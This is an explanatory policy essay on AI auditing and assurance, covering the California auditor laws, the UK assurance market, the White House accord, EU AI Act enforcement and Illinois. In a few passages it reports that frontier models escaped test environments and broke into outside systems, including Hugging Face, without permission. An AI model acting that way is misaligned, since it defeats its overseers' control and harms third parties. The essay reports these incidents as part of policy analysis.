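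As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) both define a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If the health service were in California and hired someone to count the chatbot's overdose recommendations for its own information, that test would probably not be a covered audit.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
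|---|---|---|
| Whom it affects | Auditors that want the title "independent verification organization" | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
| Is it voluntary for auditors? | Yes | No, they must register |
| Must AI companies undergo an audit? | No | No |
| Key date | The state must develop its criteria by 1 January 2028 | The registry must exist, and the duty to register begins, on 1 January 2029 |
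| May the auditee pay? | Yes, at market rates that don't depend on the result | Yes, if the payment is reasonable |

SB 813 states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California, but StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". AB 1405 bars unregistered people only from conducting covered audits, but the Transparency Coalition writes that it bars them from conducting any AI audit.

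AB 1405 has the more detailed independence rules. Auditors may not take on a covered audit if they have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not evaluate a system or control that they helped to design or run. A firm must keep an employee off an audit if that person worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

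People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while it is under way, but they can do so the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Under the final rule, an auditor who hopes for a job offer still has a reason to be lenient.

Licensed accountants must register too, but they can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement spares accountants from duplicate rules, though the board may have little experience judging whether a test of a language model was sound.

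Registration under AB 1405 doesn't prove that an auditor is competent, since it requires no examination. Auditors list their certifications, describe their methods and explain why they consider those methods reliable, and the state publishes what they provide with a notice that it doesn't endorse them. The public can report misconduct, and the state may remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

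Neither law does much to make assessors' findings public. Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the auditee a report that covers any faults, suggested remedies and gaps in the evidence, but the auditee doesn't have to show it to anyone else. Organisations designated under SB 813 must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at particular companies.

Under SB 813, a company sued over harm from its AI system can still cite an audit to a recognised standard as relevant evidence in its defence, though the audit doesn't settle the case. This makes lenient auditors more dangerous, since a weak audit could help a careless company in court.

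Brundage and colleagues had hoped for progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from auditees paying their auditors, but California has written such payment into law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. In December, Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reported on a further proposal, the Assure Act, which would put outside auditors inside the largest developers.

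### Virginia's study

Virginia considered a stricter approach and then postponed the decision. As introduced, House Bill 797 would have created a state licence for organisations that assess AI, according to VPAP's *Virginia Information Technologies Agency; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026). The final law, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), instead requires the commission to study whether such a system is feasible. The study must cover the risks of AI used in the state, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and how much a scheme would cost. If the commission recommends a scheme, it must also assess whether licences are practical and which agency could issue them.

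The report was due on 1 November 2026, and the study had a budget of $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)). The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended, but the law doesn't commit legislators to one.

### Who gets to be an assessor

Strict entry rules could shut out some of the best critics. A large accountancy firm can easily pay annual fees, maintain written procedures and keep records for the ten years that AB 1405 requires, while a civil-society group or a university team may not be able to. People without formal credentials have exposed many faults in AI assurance, including the missing and faulty bias audits that outside researchers found in New York.

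The California laws allow such work. SB 813's definition of an auditor includes academic institutions and non-profits. A university team that studies a public chatbot for its own research probably doesn't need to register under AB 1405, because it isn't examining a company's internal controls, but a charity that wanted to check whether those controls met state law probably would. The state can't charge more than the reasonable cost of running the registry, but each auditor's share could be high if few register.

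The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Entry rules could contribute to both problems if they admit only firms that developers already hire, because the developers' concerns would then shape what assessors look for. None of the partners techUK names in the British consortium represents patients, job applicants or other people affected by AI systems.

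Brundage and colleagues propose letting people without accreditation do defined parts of an audit and training academics to take on more. They also want legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, since a developer can otherwise suspend their accounts or threaten to sue. A licence seems most useful for those who sign formal opinions based on confidential evidence, because readers can't check that evidence as they can when researchers publish their data and methods.

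## How governments encourage assurance without requiring it

Competent assessors also need clients. A government can create demand by making audits compulsory or by trying to make them worth buying. Buyers and sellers often have their own reasons to want an audit, since the developer of a good AI system loses money when buyers can't tell it from a bad one.

### How good systems leave a market

Suppose hospitals are shopping for software that reads X-rays. Half of the systems are good, and each of these is worth £100,000 to a hospital and costs its developer £80,000 to supply. The other half are bad, and each is worth £20,000 and costs £10,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £60,000. The developers of good systems would lose £20,000 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Once hospitals realise that only bad systems remain, the price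 falls to £20,000. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, with second-hand cars as his main example.

A reliable audit that costs 10 means that selling the good systems can be profitable again. Their developers spend 90 in total and can charge up to 100, while the developers of bad systems have no reason to pay for an audit they would fail.

If the audit passes half of the bad systems, their developers will apply, because an even chance of a much higher price is worth more than the fee. With 50 good systems and 50 bad ones, auditors certify all the good ones and 25 of the bad ones, so a certified system is worth about 73 on average. Developers of good systems need 90, so they leave again.

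The table shows what happens at other error rates if every developer applies.

| Share of bad systems that pass | Average worth of a certified system | Do good developers stay if the audit costs 10? | Do they stay if it is free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | 84 | No | Yes |
| 50% | 73 | No | No |

Good developers stay only if the audit fails at least six of every seven bad systems. If a government paid the whole fee, failing two of every three would be enough. But an audit that passes half of the bad systems drives good developers away even when it is free, so a subsidy can't make up for quality that poor.

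Unlike the buyer in the example, some buyers don't suffer when a system is bad. An employer that buys biased hiring software may never notice, because the rejected applicants bear most of the harm. If an audit costs 10, saves the employer 4 and saves applicants 15, it is worth doing, but neither the employer nor the vendor will pay for it. Better information for buyers doesn't solve this problem. Somebody has to pay for the audit on the applicants' behalf or make the employer pay for the harm.

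### Research money and free guidance

Governments fund research on assurance because firms invest too little in inventing better tests, which others, including their rivals, can copy. A successful project makes audits more accurate or cheaper. Funded research can also produce a method that nobody adopts. Researchers may lack access to the systems they want to test, or assessors' clients may be satisfied with a simpler check.

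Free guidance and software address a different weakness, which is that many buyers don't know what to ask for. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders, interviews and focus groups. In industry, 98% had heard of risk assessments, but only 62% had heard of bias audits and 35% of red teaming. Only 44% of survey respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI systems complied with existing UK rules. In response, DSIT planned an online platform with information on assurance, a toolkit for smaller companies and a guide to terminology.

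Guidance can explain how to commission an audit but may not give a company a reason to pay for one. DSIT found that most users of assurance wanted to protect their reputations and might not appreciate its other benefits. A company with that motive will check for faults that could embarrass it but may ignore faults that customers would never discover. The public relied on shortcuts such as familiar brands and certification marks. This makes a trustworthy mark valuable, but a mark with lenient standards would reassure people just as much.

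### The state as a customer

A government can also encourage assurance through its own purchasing. A health service buying a chatbot that answers questions about medicines can require in the contract that an independent assessor test it on real patients' questions and repeat the test after each major update. The supplier then has to produce the evidence to win the sale, and private hospitals can ask to see it too.

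A large public buyer is useful because it can share the results of one test with many organisations. Suppose a thorough test costs £200,000 and 40 hospitals are considering the same chatbot. If they split the cost, each pays £5,000, but every hospital would rather wait for another to pay. A central purchasing body can commission the test once and give them all the results.

Procurement fails when officials treat the evidence as a formality. A purchasing officer who needs a certificate to complete a file may accept one that covers the wrong product, or a test that the supplier designed around its own strengths. Strict requirements can also exclude small suppliers that can't afford the tests, leaving the public fewer products to choose from. A government has little leverage over a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, especially if officials want the product more than the company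 wants the contract.

Governments also support the development of standards, which make purchasing requirements easier to write. They pay for measurement research, send experts to standards committees and encourage countries to recognise one another's certificates. But committees work slowly, and large companies can afford to send more people to them than patient groups can. A committee that needs everyone's agreement may also choose a pass mark that every member's product already meets, in which case assessors would apply it consistently and still pass bad systems.

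### Safe harbours

A legal safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions, such as passing an audit. This can create demand for assurance even when customers don't ask for evidence. If a developer expects to pay £300,000 in claims over its product, an audit that removes the liability is worth up to that much to the developer.

Immunity from claims is worth most to the developers with the most dangerous products. A careless developer that expects claims of £900,000 gains three times as much from passing an audit as a rival that expects £300,000, and can afford to keep looking for a lenient auditor. Immunity also weakens the incentive to improve after the audit. Suppose a new filter would cost £50,000 and prevent £100,000 of harm. A developer liable for the harm will install the filter, but an immune one may not.

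Legislators can limit these effects by protecting a company only against claims about risks the audit examined, and only until the model changes. They can also let courts treat an audit as evidence of care without making it decisive, as California did when it dropped the immunity in an early version of SB 813. Narrower protection is safer but gives companies less reason to pay for the audit.

### Insurance

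Insurers can reward safety every year through lower premiums. Suppose a chatbot supplier has a 2% chance each year of a £10 million claim, so its expected annual loss is £200,000. If an audit leads it to fix faults and this halves the risk, the expected loss falls by £100,000. An insurer could then offer an £80,000 discount, which would more than cover a £60,000 audit. The insurer also has a reason to reject a worthless audit, because it pays the claims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company follows this approach by combining insurance with its AIUC-1 standard.

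To set the discount, an insurer has to know how much safer an audited system is, but AI products change faster than claims accumulate. The law is unsettled too. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). An insurer that can't predict whether a court will hold its client responsible may charge everyone a high price or exclude AI from the policy.

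Shared models create another difficulty for insurers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about 10 claims a year and almost never more than 20. If all the clients use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The average payout is £10 million a year in both cases, but a £1 billion loss in one year could bankrupt the insurer.

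A government can help insurers by collecting incident reports for them to use as data, or by agreeing to cover losses above some limit. But capping an insurer's losses weakens its incentive to look for the worst risks, just as an exclusion in the policy would. The developer's incentive is limited too, because it can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it causes.

### Britain's bet on an assurance industry

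The UK treats assurance both as a way to make AI safer and as an industry that could grow. DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in 2024, with about 12,600 employees and a gross value added of £1.01 billion (the value of their output minus the cost of what they buy from other firms). Relative to economic activity, this made the UK market larger than those of the United States, Germany and France.

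The figure covers 225 AI developers and includes consulting, training and software as well as assessments, so it does not measure independent checking. The 84 firms that specialise in AI assurance account for about £360 million of the total. Part of their income comes from advice, which the accountancy profession's standards exclude from assurance.

The government has published two projections for 2035:

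| Value in 2035 | Condition | Growth a year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | The market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many barriers remain | About 18.5% |
| Over £18.8 billion | The UK removes barriers to widespread AI adoption | About 30% |

The larger number, from the UK government's 2025 roadmap, is almost three times the smaller one and would require 11 years of very fast growth. For comparison, DSIT valued Britain's mature cyber security assurance industry at nearly £4 billion. The condition is also about the use of AI in general, on the assumption that companies that adopt AI will pay someone to check it. But DSIT's research found weak demand because customers did not understand the risks, the rules or the value of assurance.

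DSIT's report presents even the smaller projection in two ways. In the foreword, the minister wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", but the analysis reaches that figure by assuming that past growth continues with many of the barriers still in place. Reaching £6.53 billion therefore wouldn't by itself show that the government's programme worked.

The most direct subsidy in the 2025 roadmap is the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, worth £11 million, or about 1% of the industry's estimated value added in 2024. The government intended it for new ways to identify and reduce the risks of highly capable AI, and planned to open the first round in spring 2026. This is a sensible use of a small sum, because few ordinary customers would pay to develop such methods. But money alone won't give researchers access to the models. Assurance firms told the government that clients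 withheld information because they wanted to protect trade secrets, gave priority to delivering products, or were unaware of the risks.

These plans date from Keir Starmer's government. The professional consortium described earlier began work in June 2026, but it is unclear how much of the rest his successor's government will keep.

### Malta's certificate

Malta offered voluntary AI certification long before most governments had an assurance policy. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, created in 2018, offered certification for blockchain software and, from 2019, for AI systems. Applicants had to hire a systems auditor registered with the authority, so it also had some control over the assessors.

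Malta's voluntary certification scheme should have been a useful test of demand for state-backed AI certificates, but it is unclear how many systems the authority has certified. Low uptake would also have several possible explanations. Buyers might not value the certificate, or might never have heard of it. Malta is also a small market, and a developer that sells mainly in Germany gains little from a Maltese certificate if German hospitals don't recognise it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether buyers who understood the certificate paid more for certified systems.

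### Testing by government institutes

Some governments test AI models themselves, the UK through its AI Security Institute and the United States through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The State of Brand, a business website, reported in 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, and that all five major US developers were taking part voluntarily.

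A government institute doesn't need fees from the developer, and its staff can use classified knowledge. An expert who knows how attackers have broken into power stations can judge whether a model's advice would help another attacker. But when testing is voluntary, the developer decides what the institute sees and when, and the institute may be unable to delay a release after finding a serious fault. Governments also have mixed motives, because they may want to use the model or want their own country's companies to stay ahead.

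President Trump expanded voluntary testing with an executive order on 2 June 2026. He rejected "overly burdensome regulation" of AI in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials are meant to use this time to find and address cyber security threats, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* explains.

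Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. If one round of tests and repairs takes three weeks, 90 days leaves time for four rounds and 30 days for only one. In a single round, officials could find a fault and the developer could try to fix it, but people outside the company might not have time to check the repair before the model's public release.

Secrecy limited the scheme's value as assurance. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that representatives of several companies met in Washington in August to review a draft of the testing framework, which the White House had no plans to publish. Officials have good reason to hide individual test questions, because developers could train their models to answer them. They could still publish the risks covered, the length of the tests and what happens after a bad result. Without those details, a hospital or bank that hears the government has reviewed a model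 can't tell what the model passed. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework and develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

An article in Tech Policy Press, written while the administration was still considering pre-release reviews, also objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that a working group can't be independent if the companies under review help design it. The second objection is reasonable if it means that developers shouldn't decide which risks the government examines or what counts as a pass, but excluding them altogether would go too far, since testers need their technical help.

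### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord followed several incidents in which models had escaped the limits of a test. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

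Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyber attacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
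3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Suppose a company wants to stop its model from breaking into other computers. Engineers install software that watches for attempts. An internal team stages a break-in to see whether the software raises an alarm, and an external auditor tries a different one. If the auditor succeeds, a board committee hears about it directly, so a manager who wants to protect the launch date can't easily hide the result. Companies have long used similar layers of checks on their accounts.

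The accord had no dates at first. Members of the president's AI task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
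| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Settle the minimum standards that its controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

A company can meet the deadline for appointing an auditor by signing a contract on December 31, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. An independent auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but if it helps to write them, it will later be judging its own work.

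### What the accord leaves out

The companies promised independent checks, but the accord doesn't define independence. Desai points out that it also doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. For example, one might give a team of specialists access to its internal systems for months, while the other might pay its existing advisory firm to spend a week reading its policies.

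Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord names some risks, including cyber attacks and biological weapons, so a company that ignored these would clearly fall short. But a company could test for them in a few released products and leave out the unreleased models its staff use every day. None of the December deadlines covers publishing an auditor's findings.

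The companies also face no stated penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reported that the administration had announced no way to enforce it. A company that falsely announced an audit might still face claims from customers or investors it had misled. A company that quietly did less than it had promised would be harder to pursue, because such claims would be based on the false statement.

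The record of earlier promises is mixed. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. When researchers scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept them, the average was 54%, and the highest score was OpenAI's 83%. For protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have kept this commitment through good security that they didn't disclose, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they had.

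### The case for starting voluntarily

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start" that other measures would follow. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also thinks it is a positive step in many ways, though it leaves questions unanswered. The accord allows for the possibility that governments will eventually write the measures into law.

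A voluntary scheme can take effect sooner than a law. Congress was deadlocked in September, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. A voluntary scheme also lets assessors try different methods before legislators choose one. This matters for frontier AI because researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the main risks, and a premature law could force every company to use a poor test for years.

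A joint promise can also help companies that want to be more careful but fear losing customers. If one developer delays a launch by a month to finish an audit, its rivals may take £50 million of its sales. If all the developers wait, none loses much. But each still gains by cutting its own audit short while the others wait, so the promise will last only if the developers can check on one another.

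The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. These criticisms don't contradict the case for experimenting first, as long as the experiment produces evidence legislators can use.

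The companies could provide much of that evidence without revealing trade secrets. For each audit, they could name the auditor and publish the scope of the work, the fee, the number of serious faults found and how many remained when the board committee met. They have promised none of this so far. If they announce only that the audits took place, legislators will learn little about which kinds of audit are effective.

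## How binding regulation checks AI systems

A law can turn promises like the accord's into duties and punish companies that ignore them, but someone still has to find violations by testing systems, reading records or visiting offices. New York City gave that job to auditors hired by employers. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives most of it to the companies that make AI systems. It requires outside assessors for a few kinds of system and lets public authorities inspect the rest. Illinois has made outside audits compulsory for the largest AI developers.

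### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that reads CVs, then scores and ranks the applicants. The Act calls the software company the provider and the employers deployers. It puts most duties on the provider, whereas New York's law puts none on vendors.

The provider first has to work out which rules apply. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as the hospital's X-ray model would be. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as filtering job applications or evaluating candidates.

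A system with a listed use can be exempt from the strict requirements if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. A system that profiles people, by automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them, is never exempt. The CV-screening tool profiles applicants, so it is high-risk however much weight an employer gives its scores. In New York, by contrast, an employer can avoid an audit by giving the scores less weight.

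A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified this registration but still requires it. Outsiders can therefore see which providers claim to be exempt, and an authority can ask them why. A provider that ignores the Act altogether would still be hard to find.

### The evidence a provider must have

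Before selling the tool, the provider has to identify how it could harm people, reduce those risks, and test the tool against measures and thresholds the provider chose beforehand. For example, the tool might mark applicants down for gaps in employment, which would hurt women who took maternity leave. The training and test data must be representative enough of the applicants the tool will score, and the provider has to look for biases and correct them.

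Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, which EU law normally restricts. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose if no other data would work and if they protect it and delete it afterwards. The EU's July regulation extended this permission to employers and other deployers, and to systems that are not high-risk.

The tool must also keep automatic logs, and recruiters must be able to understand its scores and overrule them. The provider states the tool's accuracy in the instructions, then compiles a technical file on the design, data and test results. It also sets up a quality management system, meaning the policies and routines it uses to keep the tool within the rules.

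The Act sets no maximum error rate and no minimum impact ratio. If the tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, as in the earlier example, the provider has to investigate the gap and correct any bias behind it. But the provider, which wants to sell the tool, is also the first to judge whether the gap comes from bias or from real differences in qualifications.

### The provider assesses itself

The next step is the conformity assessment, which the provider of a CV-screening tool does alone. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical file shows the tool meets them too, and that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the tool in the EU database. It must keep the file and the declaration for ten years.

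No outsider has to read the file before the tool goes on sale, so the tool's CE mark is first-party assurance. An employer who mistakes it for an independent certificate will trust it too much. The mark still gives more assurance than an advertisement, because an authority can demand the evidence behind it and fine a provider that has none.

After the sale, the provider must collect data on how the tool performs. It must report serious incidents, which can include breaches of discrimination law, usually within 15 days of learning about them. If it changes the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment. Employers must follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they use it.

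### When an outsider has to check

Some high-risk systems need an assessment by a **notified body**, an organisation that an EU country has designated to check products against EU law. The provider normally chooses the body and pays it.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as screening CVs, marking exams or scoring borrowers | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The provider, if it has applied recognised standards that cover all the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
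| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as the X-ray model | Whoever the product's own law requires, which for the X-ray model would normally be a notified body |

The CV-screening tool needs no outside check, even though rejecting a qualified applicant can do serious harm. Legislators explained in the Act's preamble that certifiers' experience was mostly in product safety, so it made sense to limit outside assessment of other systems at first. A notified body can draw on decades of work with X-ray machines, for example, but nobody had comparable experience of certifying hiring software.

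Assessors are in short supply even for products. The European Union's July regulation lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices check the AI requirements too, if they have shown they meet certain conditions. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act itself. The arrangement uses existing staff, but an expert on radiation safety may know little about testing a neural network.

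The regulation also changes who picks the assessor for a few systems, mainly biometric ones. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises systems whose providers also made the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body and the provider pays. This resembles one part of the Gujarat experiment, because the provider can't choose a lenient assessor.

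### What a harmonised standard does

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague to test. Harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

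A provider that follows such a standard gains a **presumption of conformity**, which means that authorities must assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. Providers may use another method, but they must then show that that method satisfies the law.

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems in any sector. It has carried the presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The provider of the CV-screening tool can use it to organise its testing, but no harmonised standard yet specifies how accurate the tool has to be.

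Other standards were still drafts in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish *prEN 18282*, on cyber security, in January 2027 and *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, in May 2027. The logging draft reached the comment stage 15 months after its target date. If the final version is delayed by another seven months, it will be published after the rules for hiring tools begin to apply.

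### Why the dates moved

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. A July regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed them by 16 months, because the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities and assessors the Act relies on.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
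| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties, and transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray model |

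Providers do not have to take CV-screening tools through the steps above until December 2027, though data protection and discrimination law already apply. Many tools will be exempt for longer, because a provider that lawfully sells a system before the requirements start can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment until it makes a significant change. A provider with a weak tool therefore has a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements afterwards.

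### What an inspector can demand

In each EU country, a market surveillance authority enforces the rules for most high-risk systems. It can ask the provider of the CV-screening tool for the technical file and for full access to the training and test data. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the tool meets the requirements and has found that tests based on the documents and data are not enough.

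These powers give the authority much better access than New York's auditors or academic researchers have. It could rerun the provider's bias tests, try different cut-off scores, and compare the test data with the applicants employers actually score. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority can order the provider to fix it or take it off the market.

Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* lists three tiers of maximum fines, depending on the offence. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses, up to €15 million or 3% for breaking the requirements for high-risk systems, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones.

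A large maximum fine has little effect if inspections are rare. Suppose 1,000 companies in a country provide high-risk hiring tools and the authority examines 20 of them a year, chosen at random. A small provider with a turnover of €10 million faces a fine of at most €300,000. Its chance of inspection is 2%, so its expected fine is at most €6,000 a year. If proper testing costs €50,000 a year, a provider that cares only about fines will skip the tests.

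Authorities can improve these odds by following up complaints and incident reports, and an order to withdraw the tool could cost the provider far more than the fine. But a rejected applicant sees only one rejection and cannot compare it with the others. Enforcement also depends on countries having authorities in place. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact.

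The European Union's AI Office supervises a CV-screening tool if the tool's provider also built the AI model it runs on. For systems like this, the EU's July regulation lets officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. The power of entry covers only premises in the EU, so it doesn't extend to a developer's headquarters in San Francisco.

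### Rules for general-purpose models

One language model may be used in thousands of products, so its provider can't assess every use in advance. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. All providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

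Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because their models could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

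A provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, and it can do the required evaluations itself. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, independent outside evaluators should generally test these advanced models too, unless the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to check this work. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

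The office needs experts who can tell a good evaluation from a poor one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, which has also set up confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can be especially useful to a small team because they can tell it which records to request.

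### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's law firm represents such providers in the EU.

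The first hard case concerns the escapes from tests that preceded the White House accord. These include Anthropic's incidents and one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent the companies questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

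It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed in their duty to assess and reduce risks. If that argument fails, the EU will have strong powers over released models but much weaker powers over the unreleased, possibly more dangerous models that developers use internally.

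By 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

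In mid-2026 Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. California and New York also have laws on frontier models, but Cooley (2026), a law firm, notes that neither requires companies to have their compliance audited. (California's separate laws on auditors don't oblige anyone to hire one.)

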